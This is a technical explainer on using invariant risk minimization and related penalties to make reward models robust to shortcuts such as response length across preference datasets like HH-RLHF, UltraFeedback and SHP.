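# Invariant risk minimization across preference datasets for reward models

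## Reward models, preference datasets and the idea of invariance

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictive model on data from several sources. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error. IRM is also meant to find features that predict the outcome in the same way in every source, in the hope that they will still work on new sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, with image classification as its main example. Reward models, which score the output of chatbots, are a plausible application because their training data often combines datasets that different people collected under different rules.

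### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs this single number. Because no formula defines "better", developers train the reward model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response that a person or an AI judge preferred.

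The standard way to fit scores to such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that the chance of one response beating the other depends only on the difference between their scores. The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and the logistic function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns a margin m into a probability. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

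$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the preferred response, y_r the other response, and r the score. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the model's probability for the label is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the judge had chosen the other response, the margin would have been −1.5 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and a loss of 0.69.

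Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, depends only on the sign of the margin, while the loss also depends on its size. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates the difference. The loss is 0.67 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and 0.71 when it gives 0.49, almost the same, although only the first prediction is correct. A confident mistake, with probability 0.01 on the right answer, has a loss of 4.6. A model can therefore improve its accuracy on a dataset while its loss gets worse. This matters for IRM because it works on losses, while the users of a reward model mostly care about rankings.

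Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A simpler use is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, any feature that raises the score without improving the response will appear more often in the output.

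Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured one form of this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained language models against one reward model while checking the results with the other. The two agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the held-out one. Because both halves came from the same collection, a flaw common to the whole collection would have affected both reward models, and this test would not have detected it.

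### Pooled training

This research often uses three public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, contains crowdworkers' choices between pairs of chatbot replies, with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, published on Hugging Face by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, with labels inferred from users' votes. HH-RLHF is the oldest of the three and still a common test bed. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used some 70,000 training pairs from it.

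The obvious way to use several datasets is to mix them and minimize the average loss over the mixture. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimization (ERM), where "risk" means average loss; for preference data, a plainer name is "pooled training". Cui and colleagues trained their reward model, UltraRM, this way on UltraFeedback, SHP, Anthropic's helpfulness data and a set of comparisons between summaries. Compared with a version trained only on UltraFeedback, pooling raised accuracy from 66.7 to 71.0 percent on the helpfulness data, from 66.8 to 74.0 on the summaries and from 68.4 to 73.7 on SHP. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which neither version trained on, accuracy barely changed, from 65.1 to 65.2.

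Cui and colleagues take that last figure as a sign of how well UltraFeedback transfers on its own. It could equally mean that most of what the model learned from the three added datasets was true only of those datasets, and one held-out dataset is not enough to tell which reading is right.

Length is the standard example of a cue that may predict preferences in one dataset but not in another. *Data Checklist* (2024) tested how much a model can learn about SHP's labels from the length of the two comments. Pairs without a length difference still held usable information, but some of the information that predicts the votes is found only in relative length. It is less clear whether length is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in some sources without being what makes a response better, because a longer answer to a cooking question, for example, may be more useful.

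Pooling preference datasets does not stop a reward model from learning a shortcut that predicts preferences in the pooled data. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and the longer response wins 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. A reward model that uses only length does best on the mixture by scoring the longer response 1.73 higher, which is log(0.85/0.15). Its average loss falls to 0.42, from 0.69 when it scores both responses equally, even though it ignores their content. On a dataset where the longer response wins only 10 percent of the time, the same model ranks one pair in ten correctly and its average loss is 1.72, far worse than the 0.69 from equal scores.

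A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so it could learn something better than length. Lopez-Paz describes a hypothesis about why it might not, which is that models that minimize training error quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most of the examples and then memorize the exceptions. If so, an easy cue that usually works removes much of the pressure to learn a harder one.

### Environments and the invariance principle

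Arjovsky and colleagues start from a similar failure in images. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, but most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it learns the color of the ground. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with 80 percent of cows on grass in one and 90 percent in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength differs, while the shape of a cow stays the same. This difference suggests that the classifier shouldn't rely on grass, but researchers lose that evidence if they shuffle the two sets together.

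In invariant risk minimization, an environment is a portion of the data that comes from one distribution, such as one country, laboratory or time of collection. For reward models, the natural candidate is a preference dataset or a separately collected batch within one. The principle is to find features of the input such that the best predictor using them is the same in every environment.

In symbols, let Φ be the function that turns an input into features, and let w be the predictor that turns the features into an output. In a reward model, Φ would be most of the network and w its final layer. Write R^e for the risk in environment e, and 𝓔_tr for the set of training environments. IRM is the problem

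$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The part on the left is ordinary training, which fits features and a final layer w to make the total risk small. The condition on the right adds a separate test for each environment, which holds the features fixed and finds the best final layer for that environment alone. If a different w would lower the risk in any environment, the features fail the test. The problem has two levels because checking the condition means solving a minimization inside the main one.

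The length example fails this test. With length as the only feature, the best margin is 1.39 in the 80 percent dataset and 2.20 in the 90 percent dataset, so no single final layer is best for both. A feature that picked out the preferred response 75 percent of the time in each dataset would pass, because the best margin would be 1.10 in both, even though it would predict less well than length in either one. IRM thus trades some accuracy within each dataset for invariance across them. For losses of the Bradley–Terry kind, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the probability of the label given the features be the same in every environment. Features that carry no information can also satisfy this condition, which is why IRM also seeks a low total risk.

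The two-level problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers add a penalty to the average loss. Examples are IRMv1, which is Arjovsky and colleagues' own approximation, and V-REx, a later method that penalizes differences between the environments' risks.

### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a rule based only on shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. They then colored each image red or green to match its final label, except for 20 percent of the images in one training environment and 10 percent in the other, which got the opposite color. In the test environment, 90 percent of the images got the opposite color, so the relationship between color and label seen in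 training is mostly reversed.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Pooled training on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule without color | 75 | 75 |

Color predicts the label correctly 85 percent of the time across the two training environments, and shape 75 percent. When they disagree, following color gives a lower average loss, and the pooled model mostly does so. Its training accuracy is two points above 85 percent, probably because it memorized some images. Compared with the pooled model, IRM loses more than 16 points of accuracy on the training environments and gains almost 50 on the test environment. It does not quite match the accuracy of a model trained without color, and its test accuracy varied more between runs than that of any other method in the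 table.

Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would have picked the pooled one. Arjovsky and colleagues built the task to have this property, so their result doesn't show how often real preference data has it. Something similar happens within SHP. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on one of its forums will do poorly on an unrelated one, with cooking and car forums as their example. But the poor performance could come from new subject matter as easily as from shortcuts.

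### What the method assumes

IRM can work only if shortcuts vary between the training environments while the relation between the useful features and the label stays the same.

If color in Colored MNIST had matched the label 85 percent of the time in both training environments, it would have passed the invariance test as easily as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require some diversity among the training environments. Similarly, if crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Reddit users all favored long answers to the same degree, both IRM and pooled training would produce a reward model that kept length as a predictor. Splitting one dataset at random does not help either, because the pieces all have the same distribution.

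A stable relation between useful features and labels is a strong requirement, because judges can disagree about what a good response is and some pairs of datasets reflect different aims. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, so some features must have predicted preference in one kind of data and rejection in the other. Yet a model trained on both kinds of data learned both preferences, presumably because the prompt shows which one applies. A feature such as "suits this kind of request" might therefore be stable even where simpler features are not.

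Even judges who agree about quality can break this assumption if some are more careful than others. Suppose careful judges in one dataset pick the better response 90 percent of the time, and hurried judges in another pick it 75 percent of the time. The best margin for the same difference in quality is then 2.20 in the first dataset and 1.10 in the second, so quality fails the IRM test and the method may discard it when it should keep it. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) studies settings in which the environment directly affects the outcome, and concludes that enforcing invariance there may remove information useful for robust prediction.

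The two assumptions are also in tension. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain precisely why. If environments differ only in their inputs, and the probability of the label given the full input is the same everywhere, pooled training and IRM reach the same solution with enough data, and neither has a clear advantage with less. IRM does better when the shortcut is caused by the label or shares a hidden cause with it, because pooled training then keeps using the shortcut no matter how much data it gets. Colored MNIST is such a case, because the experimenters chose each image's color based on its label. When Ahuja and colleagues made a version in which color and label were linked only through the selection of images, the two methods performed about equally well.

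A judge reads the prompt and both responses before choosing between them, so the verdict cannot affect the length of a response. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when people produce labels from the inputs in a consistent way, training on pooled data has a good chance of succeeding. With plenty of data and a capable model, IRM therefore has an advantage on preference datasets mainly when judges in different datasets give different weight to shortcuts such as length but agree about everything else.

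## The case for penalizing differences between data sources

Supporters of an invariance penalty expect shortcuts to be stronger in some preference datasets than in others, because crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Reddit voters probably agree about much of what makes an answer good but have different habits. If a cue predicts preferences well in one dataset and poorly in another, that is a reason to distrust it, but training on pooled data doesn't use this information.

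The penalty also needs little extra information, because a developer who combines datasets already knows where each preference pair came from. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) note in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that labels for the shortcuts themselves are harder to get. Their method handles several shortcuts at once by penalizing correlations between the reward and features such as length or tone. But someone has to choose those features and find a way to measure each one, so a shortcut that nobody thought of stays in the reward model.

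In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for text classifiers. IRM does not need labels for the affected groups, as some rival methods do, or assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real signal, as others do.

Even a known shortcut can be hard to remove by hand. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tried to remove the length shortcut by discarding preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On the WebGPT comparisons, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. On RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

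Another of their experiments weakens the argument somewhat, because it shows that an invariance penalty is not the only remedy that works without specifying the shortcut. They added training pairs in which a response written for the prompt, even a rejected one, is preferred to a response written for a different prompt. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and raised accuracy by a point.

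### How much shortcuts differ between datasets

The argument depends on shortcuts varying in strength between sources. Length is the easiest shortcut to check, because a rule that always picks the longer response needs no training. Singhal and colleagues applied this rule to three datasets, and *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports the same measurement for HH-RLHF and SHP. The fourth column of the table gives the margin that would minimize the loss if length were the only feature.

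| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Longer response preferred (%) | Best margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judges | 55.7 | 0.23 | Singhal and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 58.9 | 0.36 | *Best-of-Venom* |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6 | 0.39 | Singhal and colleagues |
| SHP | Votes on Reddit | 62.3 | 0.50 | *Best-of-Venom* |
| RLCD | Prompts written to produce better and worse replies | 63.1 | 0.54 | Singhal and colleagues |

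The best margin for length more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the differences are small next to the one in Colored MNIST, where the best margins for color were 1.39 and 2.20 in the two training environments. The correlation between length and preference also has the same sign in all five datasets. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and found that preferred responses were generally longer than rejected ones. A reversal like the one in the Colored MNIST test environment may therefore be rare for length, at least at the level of whole datasets.

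A weak cue in the labels can still have a large effect on a reward model. The WebGPT labels follow length less than any others in the table, yet among the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, the reward model trained on WebGPT had the highest correlation with length. They found that reward models learned little from most pairs and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length. The effect carried over to language models trained against these reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

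The percentages in the table depend on both how judges respond to length and how much the two responses differ in length. If most pairs in a dataset are nearly equal in length, the longer response will win about half the time even if the judges strongly prefer long answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reduces this problem for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four human judgments each, by counting only pairs in which one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response wins 73 percent of those judgments, and the figure changes little with a cutoff of 1.25 (about 71 percent) or 3 (about 74 percent). Measuring several datasets this way would give better evidence for the premise than the whole-dataset percentages do.

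The preference for formatting seems to differ between datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that when only one response used lists or similar structure, people chose that response 65.5 percent of the time. The estimate in *BA-DPO* implies a corresponding figure of about 73 percent for MultiPref. The two papers may define formatting slightly differently, so some of this gap could come from the measurement.

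The largest differences appear in features that researchers did not choose in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a small network on each of seven datasets to find features that often differ between paired responses, then estimated how each feature affects a response's chance of winning when the difference in length is held fixed. Informal language or slang raises a response's win rate by 7 points on Reddit, but the HH-RLHF judges dislike it. Refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points in LMArena, where users vote on chatbot answers, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

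These reversals are much stronger evidence than length that preference cues depend on the source, but they don't show that the cues are shortcuts. A penalty that made a reward model ignore slang might improve it, whereas one that made it ignore refusals would remove part of what the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF is meant to teach. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets may encode contradictory signals, and the view that the datasets apply different standards starts from the same concern.

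### Evidence from text classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains reward models with IRMv1 or V-REx on several preference datasets and compares them with equally tuned pooled training. The best evidence that such penalties can work on text comes from classifiers. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed. They built two training environments where a shortcut predicted the label at different rates, for example 70 and 90 percent of the time, and a test environment where the relationship was reversed. They did this for three datasets and three ways a shortcut can arise.

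IRM beat pooled training in all nine test environments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was always worse on held-out data from the training environments, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The task most like reward modeling was predicting whether readers had found a book review helpful. On that task, IRM raised test accuracy from 11.7 to 67.2 percent when the label determined the shortcut, from 50.1 to 63.8 percent when the label and shortcut shared a hidden cause, and from 54.4 to 72.1 percent when they were linked only by how examples were selected.

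The last of these results is surprising because Ahuja and colleagues found little difference between the methods when selection alone linked color and label. One likely reason is that a linear layer on fixed features can express far less than a fully trained network. A pooled model with only a trained linear layer may keep using the shortcut where a larger one would learn the real signal. If so, the gain under selection bias is weak evidence about modern reward models, because developers usually train the whole network. Grunenwald and colleagues also caution that a large model may satisfy the penalty without generalizing any better.

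In tests that varied the difference between training environments, IRM often began to help at small differences, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. This is encouraging because the length figures span only a modest range. However, the shortcuts in most of these tests matched the label about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for length in preference data.

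Grunenwald and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which the shortcut was the link between gender and profession in biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99 percent of the time in one environment and 80 percent in the other, then reversed the link at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4 percent with pooled training and 78.8 percent with IRM. The gain was 43.9 points for the five most similar pairs, such as physician and nurse, and 26.9 points for the five least similar. The penalty thus helped most where the real signal was hard to learn, and the same may be true of preference pairs in which both responses are decent.

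The results were less favorable when the shortcut carried some meaning. The researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4 to 67.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. A penalty one-tenth as strong raised overall test accuracy from 73.9 to 74.5 percent, but most of the sensitivity to names remained. Length is probably more like the actors' names than like a meaningless token.

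In all these experiments the researchers built or resampled the environments so that the shortcut would vary. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude from earlier work that invariant learning works best under these conditions, and they report that using natural text genres as environments had brought limited benefits.

### Group invariant learning

The closest positive result in chatbot training comes from Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, presented at ICLR 2024. They applied the idea to the policy, the language model that writes the responses. They worried that reinforcement learning quickly gains reward on easy examples and neglects hard ones, so they wanted a policy whose average return (the total reward it collects on a response) is similar across groups of data.

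They had no group labels, so training alternates between two stages. In the first, a classifier assigns each sampled response a probability of belonging to one of two groups. It shares a network with the critic, the part of PPO that predicts returns, and its training objective rewards it for making the groups' average returns as different as possible. In the second stage, the policy learns to earn a high return while keeping that difference small:

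$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), R_2(\theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the usual expected-return objective, R_1 and R_2 for the average returns of the two groups, and β for the penalty strength. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the averages. The penalty has the same form as V-REx, with returns in place of losses. Because the classifier keeps learning too, the groups change as the policy improves.

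PPO for language models usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Zheng and colleagues also multiply this penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the higher-return group, which lets the policy change more on hard examples.

They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using HH-RLHF for dialogue and Reddit posts for summarization. GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting model's responses with those of four other models. One of these was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the method won and lost according to GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

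| Opponent | Harmful prompts, win / loss (%) | Helpfulness prompts, win / loss (%) | Summaries, win / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.9 / 19.8 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| DPO | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |

The method wins more often than it loses in every comparison, although its lead over DPO on harmful prompts is negligible. Human judges gave similar results, with 38.7 percent wins and 25.8 percent losses against PPO with a KL penalty on harmful prompts. GPT-4's summarization results are harder to interpret, because its instructions were to assess potential harm even when comparing summaries. The paper's significance test is also weak evidence, because it checks whether wins, ties and losses depart from equal thirds, and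 an unusual number of ties could make the result significant even if wins and losses were equal.

Zheng and colleagues removed each component in turn to find out which mattered. They also tried two other robust objectives on the groups that their classifier inferred. Group DRO maximizes the return of the worst group, and their version of Just Train Twice (JTT) keeps the usual objective but gives that group extra weight. Every row below shows a comparison against PPO with a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

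| Version | Harmful prompts, win / loss (%) | Helpfulness prompts, win / loss (%) | Summaries, win / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Without the group term | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Group DRO | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| JTT | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |

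Without the group term, the lead on harmful prompts shrinks from 14.5 points to 1, so the term clearly contributes. The adaptive KL penalty also accounts for a good part of the result. Without it, the lead falls to 6.7 points, below those of Group DRO (9.3) and JTT (12). If those two ran without the adaptive penalty, the variance term was the weakest of the three objectives on harmful prompts, though still the strongest on the other two tasks.

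The gains also depend on keeping the penalty small. All the figures above use a penalty strength of 0.01. At 0.05, the method loses slightly more summary comparisons than it wins. At 1, it also does worse on harmful prompts, losing 36.9 percent of comparisons and winning 27.4 percent.

On prompts from datasets not used in training, the method still did better than the methods it was compared with. On summaries, it lost to PPO without a KL penalty in 32.2 percent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 12.8 percent for news articles. This is encouraging for invariance in general, but the inferred groups separate high-return examples from low-return ones and may not correspond to datasets or shortcuts. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether dataset labels make good environments.

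It also leaves the reward model unchanged. The penalty equalizes returns measured by that model's scores, so if the model overvalues length, a policy can earn high and equal returns by writing long answers in both groups.

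## How invariance penalties are written for preference pairs

To change what the reward model learns, a developer has to add the penalty to its training loss. The Bradley–Terry loss of a pair depends only on the margin, so the main penalties reduce to averages over margins, which are easy to compute for each data source.

### IRMv1 on the margin

For IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the two-level IRM condition with a simpler check. They treat the entire model as the features and multiply its output by a fixed number, w = 1. If a slightly different w would lower the risk in some environment, the model fails the check there. The penalty is the squared slope of the risk at w = 1, and the penalty strength λ sets how much it counts:

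$$\min_{r} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(r) + \lambda \, g_e^2 \Big], \qquad g_e = \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot r)\Big|_{w=1}$$

Multiplying every reward by w multiplies every margin m by w, so the loss of a pair becomes −log σ(wm). Differentiating this and setting w = 1 gives

$$g_e = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\, m\,\sigma(-m) \,\big]$$

where 𝔼_e is the average over pairs from source e. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of 1.5 contributes −0.27 to this average, and a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −1.5 contributes +1.23. The two kinds balance when the model ranks 82 percent of such pairs correctly, which is exactly the probability that a margin of 1.5 implies. A negative g_e means that the model is underconfident on that source and that larger margins would lower the loss. A positive one means that it is overconfident. Because the loss is convex in w, a slope of zero means that no other scale would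 do better, so the total penalty is zero only if one reward scale is optimal in every source.

If the reward depends only on length and scores the longer response higher by a, the slope is a(σ(a) − q), where q is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. In the earlier example with shares of 80 and 90 percent, pooled training sets a to 1.73. The slopes are then 0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty is 0.0075 in each source. A feature that is right 75 percent of the time in both sources has no penalty but a higher loss, 0.56 compared with 0.42 for length. If these are the only two options, IRMv1 switches to the stable feature at a penalty strength of about 20.

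In real preference data, the shares are 58.9 percent for HH-RLHF and 62.3 percent for SHP, and the penalty at the best shared margin for length is about 0.00005 in each, 140 times smaller than in the example. Length lowers the average loss by only 0.02 on these datasets, but the penalty strength must still exceed 400 to outweigh that gain.

Some reward differences between sources do not affect the preference loss, because the loss depends only on the margin between the two scores in a pair. If a reward model adds 3 points to every response to a certain prompt, the margin stays the same. The same is true of any constant that depends only on the prompt or the data source, since both responses in a pair share them. The average reward in a source is therefore arbitrary, and penalizing differences in average reward would not help the model. The scale of the reward does matter, because doubling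 every score doubles the margins and changes the loss.

### The link to calibration

A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80 percent of the time. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, connect this property to invariance. In their example, a classifier gives some patients a 90 percent probability of being ill. If 85 percent of them are ill in one hospital and 95 percent in another, the classifier probably relies on something that varies between hospitals. They prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant in the sense of IRM, and that a suitable transformation of the output makes any invariant classifier calibrated everywhere.

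To apply this to preference pairs, put the two responses in random order. Let d be the score of the first minus the score of the second, and let Y be 1 if the judge prefers the first and 0 otherwise. The slope is then

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\, d\,\big(\sigma(d) - Y\big) \,\big]$$

If the reward model is calibrated in a source, predicted and actual frequencies agree at every value of d, and the slope is zero. The slope can also be zero for an uncalibrated model, because overconfidence at some values of d can cancel underconfidence at others. Suppose d is 1 for half the pairs in a source and 3 for the other half. A calibrated model would rank 73 percent of the first half and 95 percent of the second half correctly, but the slope is also zero if the figures are 89 and 90 percent. IRMv1 would not penalize a reward model that had the first set of accuracies in one source and the second set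 in another, although the same value of d would correspond to a different accuracy in each source.

Wald and colleagues therefore penalize miscalibration. Their method, CLOvE, adds a measure of calibration error for each environment to the loss, which is zero only when the model is perfectly calibrated. They also trained 100 models with each of three methods on Colored MNIST and tested how well two quantities, both computed on held-out data from the training environments, correlated with accuracy in the test environment. The correlation was −0.92 for average calibration error and −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Calibration by source is therefore a useful diagnostic even for a developer who trains on pooled data.

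The accuracy gains in the same paper may carry over less well to reward models. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, applying CLOvE after pooled training raised group accuracy from 63.7 to 80.4 percent. Fitting a rising curve to the finished model's probabilities was enough to raise it to 77.0 percent. Such a curve can help a toxicity classifier by moving the threshold at which a comment counts as toxic, but it cannot help a reward model rank pairs, because the response with the higher score still scores higher afterward.

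### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that their simplified check was weaker than the original condition, but left open whether models that are not invariant could pass it and still have a low loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that such models can do so in a setting with only two binary features.

Their setting is a simplified Colored MNIST. In one version, shape matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment, while color matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other. They used squared loss and made the IRMv1 condition strict, which corresponds to an infinite penalty strength. In a test environment where color matched the label only 10 percent of the time, the loss was 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for strict IRMv1.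 Strict IRMv1 relied on color even more than pooled training did. Adding environments would not have helped as long as color matched the label more than 72 percent of the time in all of them.

Kamath and colleagues report the same failure for the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Their example also applies to preference pairs because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin, a symmetry they assume in their analysis. Suppose judges prefer the more accurate response 95 percent of the time in both sources, and the longer one 80 percent of the time in one source and 90 percent in the other. Suppose also that accuracy and length are independent given the label. A reward model adds one weight for being more accurate and another for being longer. Solving their equations for this case gives the following results.

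| Objective | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Loss, longer wins 80% | Loss, longer wins 90% | Loss, longer wins 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 2.94 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strict IRMv1 | 2.94 | 2.04 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The weight of 2.04 makes the slope exactly zero in both sources. It also gives a lower training loss than ignoring length, so strict IRMv1 selects it. All three reward models rank 95 percent of pairs correctly because accuracy always outweighs length, but a language model trained against the third one would have the strongest incentive to write long answers.

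In this two-feature setting, the failure occurs only if the stable feature agrees with the labels more than about 92 percent of the time. Preference labels are usually less predictable than that, as the accuracies of at most 74 percent for Cui and colleagues' pooled reward model suggest, so this failure is unlikely with noisy human labels. But a real reward model has thousands of features and only one condition per source, so the slopes can reach zero in many other ways. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives an example of a model that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 objective but does no better than pooled training when tested on distant environments.

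Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST using 100 randomly chosen settings. IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training on the original task. The two did about equally well on the version designed to make IRMv1 fail, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts. The failure was more visible when the network processed shape and color separately.

Huh and Baidya explain the gap in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022). IRM fixes the probability of the label at each value of the model's output, and since that value is the same in every environment, the environments have to agree. IRMv1 fixes only an average, and in the notation used above its condition is

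$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,d\,Y\,] = \mathbb{E}_e[\,d\,\sigma(d)\,]$$

The right side depends on the size of the score differences in source e, so it varies between sources. The condition requires each source to be consistent with its own margins but does not compare sources with each other.

They propose a different condition, MRI, which compares the average output for each label across environments. For preference pairs, its practical version, MRI-v1, requires the mean margin to be the same in every source. In the accuracy and length example, this is true only if the weight on length is zero, so MRI-v1 finds the IRM solution. On the original Colored MNIST task, its test loss was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for IRMv1 and 1.44 for pooled training. However, mean margins also differ when one source contains more near ties, and then MRI-v1 would penalize a good reward model.

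### Two empty solutions

A reward model can satisfy the IRMv1 condition without learning anything invariant, most simply by giving every response to a prompt the same score. All margins, and therefore all slopes, are then zero. If the responses are in random order, the first is preferred half the time in every source, so a constant probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Only the average loss, which stays at 0.69, counts against this solution, and a strong penalty can outweigh it.

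In practice, IRMv1 can collapse to a model that returns zero for every input. When Huh and Baidya trained with its usual penalty form, the loss ended at 0.69 on all three of their classification tasks, in both training and test environments. Kamath and colleagues show that small errors in label frequencies can cause this collapse. In one of their examples with three environments, strict IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor if the label frequencies are exact. When they shifted the frequencies by half a percentage point or less to imitate a finite sample, it returned zero for every input. Random errors of half a point are typical of a source with about 7,500 pairs. With a penalty of finite strength, the results on exact and shifted data were similar until the strength passed a certain level, where the model abruptly collapsed to zero.

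The opposite solution is to fit every training pair with a huge margin. The product m σ(−m) is 0.27 at a margin of 1.5 but only 0.0005 at a margin of 10, so the slope is close to zero once the model has memorized the labels. Such a model still has no best scale, because larger margins always lower the loss a little further. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, pooled training on Colored MNIST eventually drove both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties close to zero, although neither was part of the loss. This happened because the network had fitted the training set almost perfectly.

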